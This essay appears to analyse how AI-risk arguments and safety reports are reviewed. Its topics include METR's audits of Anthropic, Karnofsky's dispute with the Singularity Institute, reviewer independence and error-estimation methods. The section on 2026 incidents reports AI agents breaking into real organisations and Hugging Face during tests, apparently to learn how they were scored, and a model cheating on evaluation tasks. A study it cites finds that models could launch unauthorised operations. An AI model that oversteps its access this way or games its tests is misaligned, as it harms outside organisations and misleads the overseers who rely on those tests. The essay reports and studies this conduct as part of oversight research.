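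Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR, the only one in the top tier, also has employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

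The new terms fix the veto and should make reviews faster, since METR no longer has to wait for Anthropic to send it a finished report, but they don't give METR much capacity. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks to answer one main question about one company.

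Bank examiners also work for regulators who can force a bank to change. None of the published terms lets METR stop a release, so for now a negative review can only embarrass or persuade a company. No release depended on the reviews described here. Opus 4 was already public when METR reviewed it, and Anthropic stated that its policy did not yet require the report. Even the power to block releases would not have addressed part of the danger METR described in November, because the acceleration came from models that Anthropic used internally and had not released.

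### What the incidents of 2026 say about the reviews

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

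None of METR's three reviews of Anthropic's reports published before July lists the weakness directly involved, which was that a test might not be properly sealed off from real systems. The reviews covered earlier models, but the fault was in the testing arrangements, which reviewers could have examined regardless of the model. METR had concentrated on whether Anthropic's tests would reveal a dangerous model, rather than on the danger that the tests themselves turned out to pose.

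METR raised related concerns in March, when it reported that Opus 4.6 had cheated on METR's tasks more often than its predecessor and warned that similar misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed. In May it published a wider study of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the study concluded that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations of their own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies had no right to approve its publication. The report was a good general warning, but its main conclusion concerned what models could get away with inside companies and did not single out badly isolated tests.

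The closest match is METR's recommendation in the pilot review. In October 2025 it advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers, so that a claim to have found nothing concerning would be more convincing. The public learned only at the end of July about break-ins during tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency's report does not establish when Anthropic found out, so the delay may have been in noticing the break-ins or in announcing them.

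Either way, the delay weakens a kind of evidence that METR had relied on. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of causing a serious incident in its first few weeks, and a safe model has no chance of causing one. If every incident becomes public immediately, a few weeks with no reported incident favours safety by 2 to 1. If half of the incidents stay hidden for months, that ratio falls to 1.33 to 1.

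The incidents show that a reviewer can examine every step of a company's written argument and still miss a practical failure that appears nowhere in it. They don't refute Anthropic's main conclusion, because the reports were about catastrophe and the three break-ins fell far short of one.

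## Choosing critics: insiders, outsiders and machines

METR's reviewers knew enough about testing AI to find weak inferences in Anthropic's reports, but they did not warn about the danger from the tests themselves.

An insider knows the argument and the standard replies to it, but probably shares some of the author's assumptions. An outsider is more likely to question those assumptions, but may attack a version of the argument that nobody holds. The better choice depends on where the errors are and who has already looked for them.

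### When another reviewer adds nothing

Suppose each reviewer misses an error half the time. If their misses are independent, two reviewers will both miss it 25% of the time, and ten will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. If they have the same blind spots, they will all miss it half the time, no matter how many reviewers there are.

Real reviewers probably fall in between. Suppose 30% of an argument's errors lie in assumptions that all insiders share, so no insider notices them, and each insider independently catches half of the rest. An outsider is less skilled, with only a 30% chance of catching any given error, but that chance is the same for errors in the shared assumptions.

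| Reviewers | Errors that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| One outsider | 70% |
| One insider | 65% |
| Two insiders | 48% |
| Three insiders | 39% |
| Two insiders and an outsider | 33% |
| Ten insiders | 30% |

The outsider is worse than an insider as the only reviewer, but better as the third if the insiders' shared assumptions hide enough errors. If they hide only 5%, a third insider is better, because three insiders miss 17% of the errors, while two insiders and an outsider miss 20%.

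Shared blind spots also make approval less informative. If a reviewer always approves a sound argument and approves a flawed one half the time, one approval favours soundness by 2 to 1. Two independent approvals favour it by 4 to 1, but two from people with identical blind spots favour it by only 2 to 1.

### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky's dispute with MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, went on long enough for us to see which of an outsider's objections lasted. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and first heard about AI risk that year. GiveWell (2010) published his view on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and it was a shame so many people laughed at them, but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors.

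Donors kept asking GiveWell about it. On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, explained why he would not recommend it. He first restated the institute's argument. Someone may soon build an AI far more intelligent than people, it will pursue some goal, and nobody will be able to stop it. Most possible goals would be disastrous for humans, so researchers need a theory of how to give it a "Friendly" one. Karnofsky had three objections:

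1. The plan was too dangerous. Even if 100 of the best experts had checked a Friendly design, he thought it more than 90% likely to end in disaster, because complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and adjust.
2. The institute had ignored a safer kind of AI. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but the user decides whether to drive it. An advanced AI could likewise be a tool, which calculates the best action and explains it, instead of an agent, which calculates the best action and carries it out. People could then use the tool to help design a safe agent.
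3. The scenario was too specific. Specialised software might transform the world first. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant.

He also doubted the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and its staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational without the achievements to support this. They also spent much of their time on activities with little connection to AI. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the organisation, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors to withhold their money.

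### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, had read a draft. He replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that reforms were already under way before the critique. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said the institute had never asked them for advice. Yudkowsky admitted in the same discussion that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

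Yudkowsky disputed the point about tools, arguing that "just explain the plan" sounds safe in English but is hard to turn into safe mathematics, because the system still has to choose among possible explanations. For example, a tool asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a patient's disease might tell him that he will certainly die soon, leading him to kill himself, which would eliminate the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also pointed out that much software already acts without asking, such as a car's stability control or a program that trades shares. A system administrator commented that once one of his own programs gave reliable answers, he usually let it act on them to save himself the trouble.

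### How the institute and its critic changed

The institute did change, but it is hard to say how much the critique contributed. MIRI (2013) explained that the institute took its new name in January 2013 because it had sold its annual conference to Singularity University and agreed to avoid confusion between the names. In November 2012 it held what MIRI later called its first research workshop, with four participants, including Paul Christiano. By February 2013 MIRI was describing a recent shift away from "movement-building". This fits Karnofsky's complaint about how the staff spent their time, but Muehlhauser gave another explanation, that the institute had needed to attract money and talented people before it could do much research. In the *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky was still asking Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser who was doing what.

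Karnofsky's views changed more than he had expected. He had assumed that AI experts ignored the institute because they knew of strong counterarguments, and his best guess was that these involved the difference between tools and agents. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he describes giving up this assumption after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in the field. He learned from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no specific reasons to dismiss it.

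Then Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made similar arguments more clearly. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it won a good deal of praise. The critics he read didn't persuade him, and no AI researcher he came across used his argument about tools. By early 2015 he believed the danger was real. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he concludes that no established field had the relevant expertise.

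Karnofsky deferred to experts' silence as if they had reviewed the argument, but mostly they had not. A rough calculation shows why this was a mistake. Suppose experts who study an argument publicly endorse it 80% of the time if it is sound and 10% of the time if it is unsound. If they have studied it, their silence is 4.5 times as likely when the argument is unsound as when it is sound. If there is only a 10% chance that they have studied it, their silence is about 1.1 times as likely.

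He had advised donors in 2012 to withhold money from MIRI, but by 2016 he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which gave it $500,000 that year while saying it still had strong reservations about the research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)*. Its total had reached almost $15 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum.

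### Which of his points held up

Karnofsky's criticisms of the organisation held up best. The institute accepted many of them, and he later said that it had improved, especially its focus. He could recognise the theft of a fifth of the small charity's budget as a management problem without knowing anything about AI.

The lack of endorsements was real, but by his own later account he drew the wrong conclusion from it.

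Karnofsky's argument about tools has held up only in part. Chatbots at first mostly answered questions, much as he had pictured. But companies have since also built agents, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and the system administrator's experience was a better guide to this than Karnofsky's analogy with Google Maps. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents anyway, but he imagined they would do it to seize power, and convenience turned out to be reason enough. By 2016 he had also conceded that modern training methods might make agents easier to build than tools and make it very hard to see how an AI reaches its answers. He could still be right that an AI that only gives advice is safer.

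In the third objection, he predicted that the institute's kind of theory would become irrelevant, and developers have so far built powerful AI by training it on data rather than by writing its goals into a formal design. He also predicted that the question of whether an AI's goals are friendly would fade away, but Anthropic now publishes reports on that question.

Nobody has tested the first objection, because nobody has produced a Friendly design for 100 experts to check. The institute agreed that designing one would be extremely hard. If Karnofsky was right, that weakened the case for the institute's solution but made its worry more reasonable.

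Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he didn't think he had been stubborn or illogical, and that new observations had changed his mind. That seems mostly fair, but he could have made one of those observations earlier. GiveWell did not begin asking AI researchers about the risk as part of an investigation until January 2014, twenty months after he published the critique. A few such conversations in 2012 might have shown him that the experts had no secret rebuttal.

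### Too much reading and too many old objections

Outsiders often complain that insiders won't take them seriously until they have read an enormous amount. Supporters of the institute had dismissed Karnofsky's objections as a layman's misunderstandings, but he had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and found no clear answer. Muehlhauser's concession suggests that Karnofsky was right to complain, since more reading would not have turned up an answer the institute had never clearly written down.

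Insiders complain that outsiders repeat objections that someone has already answered. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists about 35 recurring objections, including "AI Can be Just a Tool", and criticises skeptics who don't know the literature or who attack its weakest arguments. Yudkowsky said he had not discussed tool AI before 2012 because experts had each proposed a different "obvious" solution, such as merging humans with AI, and he could not answer them all in advance.

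Both complaints have some merit. Yudkowsky asked Bryan Caplan which of several premises he denied. The first was that intelligence can serve almost any goal, that AI is not automatically nice, and that "moral internalism" is false (roughly, that one can know what is right without being moved to do it). Caplan (2016) agreed that AI is not automatically nice, but found the rest so full of jargon that he couldn't tell whether he agreed, and wrongly assumed that it all meant about the same thing. He was a willing critic, but the jargon put him off, and he guessed at its meaning instead of asking. Yudkowsky would have fixed both problems by explaining the premise in a paragraph of plain language.

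An answer to an objection may not refute it. One objection is that AI will improve slowly enough for people to prepare. Yampolskiy replies that nobody knows how fast it will improve and that it is prudent to be ready for the worst. This may be good advice, but it gives someone who considers the worst case very unlikely no reason to change her mind.

Yampolskiy also discounts the opinions of people without training in AI safety, including most AI researchers, and warns that people in the industry have a conflict of interest. Each point is reasonable, but applying both leaves mainly AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they were already worried. A panel drawn only from them would probably have the shared blind spots in the table above.

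Even insiders hear that their criticisms are old. Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, invited questions about his doubts in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. A commenter told him that LessWrong readers had already noticed many problems with the classic arguments. That may well be true, but those problems are of little use to the next critic if nobody has written them up.

### Where critics came from and what they found

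| How the critics were found | Who they were | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Donors asked for an evaluation | Karnofsky | Bad management; unanswered objections |
| The author's organisation asked them | Carlsmith's first reviewers | Doubts about particular premises and the six-step format |
| A funder's staff suggested candidates | Many of the worried participants in the 2023 study | Cruxes, with little change of view |
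| A company hired them for their forecasting record | Superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith | Much lower estimates, with few persuasive arguments |
| They entered a contest | Lin, Pope, McGuire | Gaps in arguments; an omission in a charity model |
| They volunteered and could check models | titotal, Johnson | Errors and omissions that moved a forecast by 27 months |

Critics' findings probably depended at least as much on what they had to examine as on how they were chosen. The volunteers and McGuire found the clearest errors, but that doesn't show that volunteers are the best critics, because they were all examining published models, where a mistake changes a number. Carlsmith's reviewers had six judgements and the reasons for them, which nobody can run on a computer.

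The same few people also keep appearing in different roles. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Nick Beckstead, who later announced the Future Fund's prize, both gave Karnofsky feedback on his 2012 draft. Christiano attended MIRI's workshop, commented on Carlsmith's report and bet against Yudkowsky. Karnofsky had accused MIRI of being too selective about whose feedback it took seriously. Four years later he called effective altruists his organisation's natural "peer group" and wrote that critics who share one's basic premises are especially useful, though he also valued critics who reject them. He may have been right both times, but insiders lose a critic when an outsider comes to agree with them.

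### Remedies

One remedy is for the critic to restate the argument until its author accepts the restatement. This should prevent attacks on views nobody holds, but an author can block criticism by never accepting one. Yudkowsky said that when he showed AI designers how their designs would go wrong, most answered that this wasn't what they had meant, so he preferred to explain the flaw to a neutral judge. Such a judge could also decide whether a restatement is fair. Showing the author a draft is easier but less reliable. Muehlhauser read Karnofsky's draft but wrote after its publication that Karnofsky had misunderstood the purpose of the institute's research team.

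Organisers can also pair an insider with an outsider, as the 2023 study did in its video calls. The calls changed few minds, but a pair can find errors or cruxes without agreeing on a probability.

A third option is to let an author's opponents nominate reviewers. They should not choose all of them, because Team B's sponsors helped choose the critics after deciding what was wrong with the official estimates. In 2016, Open Philanthropy instead asked MIRI to name its five best recent papers and arranged the reviews itself, so MIRI did not choose its reviewers and could not complain that they had read only its weakest work.

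Paying people for their time, as the 2023 study did, makes a heavy reading list fairer. Authors can also shorten the list. Karnofsky promised to consider up to 50,000 words of replies that the institute officially approved, which would take a little over three hours to read at an ordinary pace. The institute had to choose which of its arguments to include.

None of these projects compared reviews that used a remedy with similar reviews that didn't, so the case for all four rests mostly on common sense.

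### AI models as critics and go-betweens

In June 2026 Mellers and colleagues published the results of an AI-assisted adversarial collaboration between two camps of psychologists. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it more when the group is also a minority in their own community. Language models extracted each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and proposed experiments. The researchers refined the proposed experiments into two preregistered studies, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants did overestimate the share, and by more when the group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

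This is encouraging, but the data may have helped more than the AI did. The psychologists could run an experiment that both camps accepted, which people arguing about AI catastrophe can't do. Mellers and colleagues had no comparison group without AI, so we can't tell from their study whether the models helped. They also did not measure how many errors a model finds in an argument.

Current models are good at programming and mathematics, so they should be most useful for checking calculations and whether code matches its description. The speedup error in *AI 2027*'s code was of this kind. It is less clear that models would notice a doubtful assumption that also appears in most of their training text.

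An author can cheaply get ten reviews from one model, but those reviews won't be independent. Models from different companies may also share blind spots, because they learn from much of the same text. Suppose two models each miss half of the errors. If their misses were independent, the second would catch another 25% of all the errors. If both miss the same 40% of all the errors, the second catches only another 10%. A model that helped write an argument will probably overlook some of the same problems when it reviews that argument.

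A model may also flatter the author. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. An author can check for this by submitting the argument twice, once as her own and once as a rival's, and comparing the verdicts. Telling the model to be harsh is a poor substitute, because a model told to find ten flaws will probably list ten whether or not they exist. The instruction also turns the model into a devil's advocate, and Nemeth's participants responded to one by thinking of more arguments for what they already believed.

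A go-between also has to seem fair to both sides. Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI can help as an impartial observer. This is plausible in a dispute about faces, but less so in one about whether AI companies are being reckless, because those companies make the models. Each side could choose a model from a different developer, and both could check the summaries before relying on them.

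## How to tell whether a review found real errors

People usually judge whether a review found real errors in an argument by counting objections or changed minds, or by asking whether everyone was satisfied. All of these measures can look good after a useless review and bad after a useful one.

### Misleading signs of success

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. One critic shows that she counted the same danger twice, which lowers her estimate to 8%. Another shows that she left a danger out, which raises it back to 10%. She has corrected two errors, but anyone who measures the review by how much it changed her estimate will conclude that it achieved nothing.

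People also change their minds for bad reasons, such as a critic's eloquence, or for reasons unrelated to the critic. Three worried participants in the 2023 study became less worried because of how politicians reacted to GPT-4, but someone who simply compared their forecasts before and after would credit the skeptics with the change. One scientist told Isch and colleagues that asking about changed beliefs was the wrong question, because science is about theory and evidence, not what scientists believed beforehand.

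The number of objections depends on how finely a critic divides them. It can also fall because a review is working and the author is fixing problems between drafts. This could explain why METR's draft review of Anthropic's pilot report listed 23 issues and the published version listed 12.

Prize money is also a poor sign of whether a review found real errors. Open Philanthropy paid $225,000 for essays that hardly changed its judges' views, and the Future Fund paid nothing because FTX collapsed.

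Participants can even be less satisfied when a review works better. In the 1986 experiment on planning groups, opposition seems to have produced better plans but less satisfied members. Agreement is also a poor guide, since only 2 of the 28 groups that initially agreed on the wrong airline pilot later chose the right one.

### Five questions to ask afterward

It is more informative to take each defect that a critic claims to have found and ask:

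1. **Verification:** Could someone who takes neither side confirm the defect from the argument, its sources and its code?
2. **Concession:** Did the author admit the defect or correct it?
3. **Size:** How far did the correction move the conclusion, with everything else left the same?
4. **Credit:** Would someone have found the defect soon anyway?
5. **Later evidence:** Did evidence that nobody had at the time support the critic on the disputed point?

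Verification matters most, because without it a concession may only show that the critic was persuasive. But all five questions have hard cases.

Nate Soares's charge that Carlsmith committed the multiple-stage fallacy is hard to verify. A third party can confirm that the mistake is possible, but whether Carlsmith made it depends on how he privately reasoned when he chose his numbers.

It is also hard to say whether Carlsmith's reply to Soares counts as a concession. He said that two of his premises might be more correlated than he had assumed, but he left both probabilities unchanged in the report. Other concessions are weak evidence of a real error because of who asked for them. When Anthropic rechecked its employees' alarming answers about Opus 4.6, for instance, some employees may have found it easier to agree with their employer than to repeat an unwelcome answer.

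The size of a correction depends on which conclusion one measures. Critics' corrections to Lifland's time-horizon model for *AI 2027* made its predicted date 27 months later, but his overall forecast was already later than the corrected date.

Errors can also interact. Suppose a model predicts that something will take 12 months, and two errors have each halved the estimate. The first correction adds 12 months and the second adds 24, regardless of which error is fixed first. To compare two critics fairly, the author should also calculate the effect of each correction alone, as the AI Futures Project did for the speedup error.

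Deciding how much credit a critic deserves for a correction means estimating whether it would have happened anyway. Karnofsky's complaints about the Singularity Institute's management were largely correct, and the institute accepted many of them, but its director said reforms were already under way. Plans dated before the critique could show which reforms those were. There is a stronger case for crediting titotal with finding the speedup error in *AI 2027*, because earlier reviewers had missed it and Lifland himself at first saw nothing wrong.

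Later evidence is the easiest to misuse, because a valid correction can make a forecast less accurate by chance. After Johnson's changes, Lifland's model gave February 2029 for a superhuman coder, and fixing the speedup error moved the date to November 2029. If a superhuman coder arrives in June 2028, the faulty forecast will be 8 months too late and the corrected one 17 months too late.

The arrival of a superhuman coder can't show whether titotal was right about the code. But events can be evidence for or against objections about the world, such as David Wallace's view that APS systems had only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070.

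### Planting errors to see who finds them

The five questions apply only to defects that someone has reported. To measure what reviewers miss, an organiser can insert known errors into a document and count how many the reviewers find. Medical journals have tried this.

In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 reports they received mentioned an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number. But reviewers who couldn't see the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection. This estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a reviewer's verdict can change even when the number of errors found doesn't.

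*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger test with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The researchers sent each reviewer three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some had face-to-face training between papers and others used a self-taught package, but neither helped much. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

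Individual reviewers vary widely around the averages. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that in a test with nine planted errors, nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none. Some errors were also easier to find than others. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers most often caught biased randomization, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

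A reviewer who finds 2.58 of nine errors catches about 29% of them. Even if every error were equally easy to find and reviewers worked independently, catching 90% would take seven reviewers.

At these rates, a clean review is only weak evidence that an argument is sound. If an argument contains three major errors and a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each, she will miss all three 36% of the time. She is therefore only about 2.8 times as likely to approve an error-free argument as one with three major errors.

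Reviewers of AI arguments might do better or worse than medical reviewers. titotal was interested enough to work out the equations behind the *AI 2027* model, which is more than most reviewers do. Software inspectors also seem to do better than medical reviewers. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found 57% of defects on average, although an inspection often involves several people. On the other hand, planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, peer reviewers identified only about a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real randomised trials.

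### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Reviewers can use capture and recapture to estimate how many errors remain, without planting any. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If many of the second batch have marks, the population is probably small. In *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Webster and Kemp (2013) trace the method to C. G. J. Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. They apply it to any search by two people.

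Suppose two independent reviewers find 10 and 8 errors, with 4 in common. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10, or 40%. If she was equally likely to find any error, her 8 should be about 40% of the total:

total ≈ (10 × 8) / 4 = 20.

Together they found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different errors, so about 6 remain.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. Webster and Kemp derive a more careful formula that allows for the small overlap being due to chance. It gives an average of 8.75 missed errors with a standard deviation of about 8.5, so the number left could easily be one or twenty. The method works much better when two people find mostly the same things. In one literature search, one person found 177 relevant papers and the other 265, with 171 in common. Webster and Kemp estimate that the two searchers together missed about four, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

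Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the argument also contains ten errors that neither reviewer could notice, perhaps because both accept the same false assumption. They still find 10 and 8 errors, with 4 in common, and estimate a total of 20, but the true total is 30.

The same thing happens if some errors are simply much harder for both reviewers to spot. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each of 10 easy errors and a 10% chance of catching each of 20 hard ones. On average, each finds 10 errors, and both find 6.6 of the same ones. The formula gives a total of about 15, which suggests that fewer than two remain unfound, when about 17 do. The reviewers look thorough because they agree about the easy errors. Webster and Kemp therefore suggest treating such an estimate of the total as a lower bound.

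Briand, El-Emam and colleagues tested estimates of this kind in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), using software specifications with 15 to 29 known defects each, including two from NASA. Estimates tended to be too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the typical estimate from the method they preferred was 27% too low. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) proposes a way to account for correlation between inspectors' findings instead of assuming that the inspectors work independently.

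Dividing up the work creates the opposite problem. If one reviewer checks the code and the other checks the historical sources, they will find few of the same errors even if together they find nearly all of them, and the estimate will be too high.

A rough estimate can still help someone decide whether to run another review. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections by two people and found that using the best of these methods to decide whether to repeat an inspection led to better decisions than never repeating one.

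### Whether these methods would work on strategy arguments

An organiser could plant errors in a forecasting model by changing an equation or entering the wrong number from a source. She could also delete a consideration that the author thinks important and see which reviewers ask about it. The draft would have to be unpublished, or reviewers might compare it with the original. She should tell them beforehand that it may contain planted errors and give them the correct version afterward, so that nobody leaves with a false belief.

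An organiser can't plant a wrong weight or starting point in the same way, because there is no agreed right answer. If the organiser changed Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty to 20%, a reviewer who accepted the new number would not have missed an error, since several of Carlsmith's real reviewers would have found 20% reasonable.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 3 real ones, she has probably found about 60% of the real ones too, which suggests there are 5 in total. According to Briand and colleagues, software engineers began trying this in the 1970s, but critics argued that planted defects were much easier to find. If that is true here too, she would have found less than 60% of the real errors, and the total would be higher than 5.

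Capture and recapture requires reviewers who haven't seen each other's work. Anthropic's pilot report had two reviewers who might have been suitable, the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR. But METR could read the internal team's draft critique, so it could have repeated an objection it would not have found alone, or skipped one because the team had already raised it. METR could have avoided both problems by submitting its own list of objections before reading the critique. titotal and Johnson both reviewed the *AI 2027* model, but critics who publish one after another have the same problem.

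Someone also has to decide when two objections are the same. Even with software requirements, Briand and colleagues needed two people to merge the inspectors' lists, because one defect could show up in several places. Matching objections is harder when reviewing an argument. Garfinkel's doubt about the role of planning could apply to either of two premises in Carlsmith's argument, so one reviewer might list it once and another twice.

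The method also assumes that everything on the final list is a real error. If half the objections are opinions, the formula estimates how many more opinions reviewers could have expressed. Organisers should therefore count only defects that a third party has verified, which limits the method mostly to calculations, code, quotations and facts. It seems worth trying for those, preferably with at least four reviewers.

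### The cases compared

The table applies the five questions to the main cases. "Unclear" means that the public evidence doesn't support an answer.

| Case | Can a third party verify a defect? | Did the author accept it? | How far did the conclusion move? | Would it have come out anyway? | Did later evidence support the critics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B's objectives panel | Yes for neglected Soviet writings, no for Soviet aims | A CIA commentary accepted the main complaint about method | Official opinion moved toward the panel, perhaps because of leaks | Unclear | Unclear |
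| Karnofsky on the Singularity Institute | Yes for management, mostly no for his predictions | Yes for much of the management criticism | More focus on research, same view of the danger | Partly, as reforms had begun | Mixed on tool AI |
| Reviews of Carlsmith's report | Rarely | Partly, in a reply to Soares | 5% stayed in the report; his own estimate rose for unclear reasons | Unclear | No for those with low timeline estimates |
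| Deworming entry in the 2022 contest | Yes | Yes | Earlier correction would have redirected $2–8 million | Unclear | Not needed |
| 2023 AI contest | Some gaps in reasoning | No known case | Little | Partly, as some points were already public | Mostly no for the interest-rate method |
| 2022 tournament | No known case | No known case | Hardly at all | Unclear | AI progress favoured the experts slightly |
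| Eight-week study | Only a typing error | Yes | Hardly at all | Probably | Too early |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | 27 months in one model | Probably not soon for the speedup error | Not needed for the code, too early for the date |
| Public bets | Yes for Barnett's badly chosen milestones | Yes | Barnett's date for transformative AI moved 23 years, mainly because of AI progress | Yes, he found them himself | Olympiad gold favoured Yudkowsky |
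| METR on Anthropic's reports | Partly, as some evidence is confidential | Yes on training pressure | Text changed, low-risk verdict stayed | Probably not from the finished text | Yes on faster AI research |

Authors mostly admitted errors when critics could inspect something definite, such as GiveWell's deworming model, the *AI 2027* code or Anthropic's account of how it trained Opus 4. When people argued about weights and starting points, they seldom proved anyone wrong but often learned where they disagreed. For example, Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed mainly over disempowerment, and the two groups in the eight-week study differed partly over timing.

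Counting concessions underestimates how often people misjudge things that nobody can check, so it doesn't show that judgements contain fewer errors than models. Lifland could not deny for long that his code did something he hadn't intended, but someone who puts a probability at 40% can nearly always keep that estimate. The AI Futures Project also offered money to people who found errors, which may have attracted critics who were good at finding them.

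Checkable errors aren't always minor. Critics added 27 months to Lifland's model, which is close to the three-year gap between his overall forecast and FutureSearch's. But in the dispute over catastrophe, the worried group's final median was about 170 times the skeptics', and nobody has identified an error that would explain more than a small part of that difference.

Psychologists who disagree can sometimes find errors and the source of their disagreement by examining their data. One participant told Isch and colleagues that, during the collaboration, their team discovered that one of its own analysis choices had partly caused its conflict with the existing theory. An outsider could check a choice like that by repeating the analysis both ways.

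### Testing whether a map of disagreement is useful

Organisers of projects like the eight-week study can reply that a clear map of a disagreement is a success even if nobody finds an error. Isch and colleagues defend adversarial collaboration similarly, arguing that many theories in social science are true only in some circumstances, so finding out when each theory holds is often more useful than declaring a winner. An arbiter they interviewed said that results usually show "both sides were perhaps exaggerating beforehand".

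A review that changes nobody's mind can still be worthwhile if it gives an accurate and usable account of the disagreement. The eight-week study suggested, for instance, that researchers who want to change minds about catastrophe should spend less time arguing about 4% economic growth and more time testing whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. But organisers can claim to have clarified a dispute after almost any discussion that changes nobody's mind, so they should say in advance what would show that their account is wrong.

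The most direct test is whether people react to evidence as they said they would. Yael, the worried participant in the organisers' example, said she would raise her estimate from 22.9% to 30.5% if METR found the dangerous abilities. Blake, the skeptic, said he would barely move. If METR finds them, the organisers can ask both again. If Yael stays at 22.9% and Blake jumps to 10%, the map of their disagreement was wrong about both of them, even if they explained their views carefully in 2023.

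This test could take until 2030, but organisers can get earlier results by including events that will resolve within months. Christiano did something similar when he wrote down how losing the olympiad bet would change his views. One such case proves little, but organisers would learn whether stated cruxes predict real changes of mind from fifty people's reactions to ten events.

A second team could also map the same dispute with different participants, without seeing the first team's results. If each team identified 20 important cruxes and 5 were the same, the capture-recapture estimate would be about 80 in total, of which the two teams had found 35. Teams recruited from the same circles would probably miss many of the same cruxes, so the true number could be higher. A small overlap might also mean that the cruxes depend on who takes part, in which case neither map describes the wider dispute.

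An organiser could test whether a map helps by recruiting new pairs of people who disagree about AI risk. Half the pairs would get the map, and the other half would spend the same time reading the original arguments. Each pair would then have an hour to write down a question whose answer would bring their estimates closer together. If the pairs without the map found equally good questions, the map would have added little beyond what people can learn from the original arguments.
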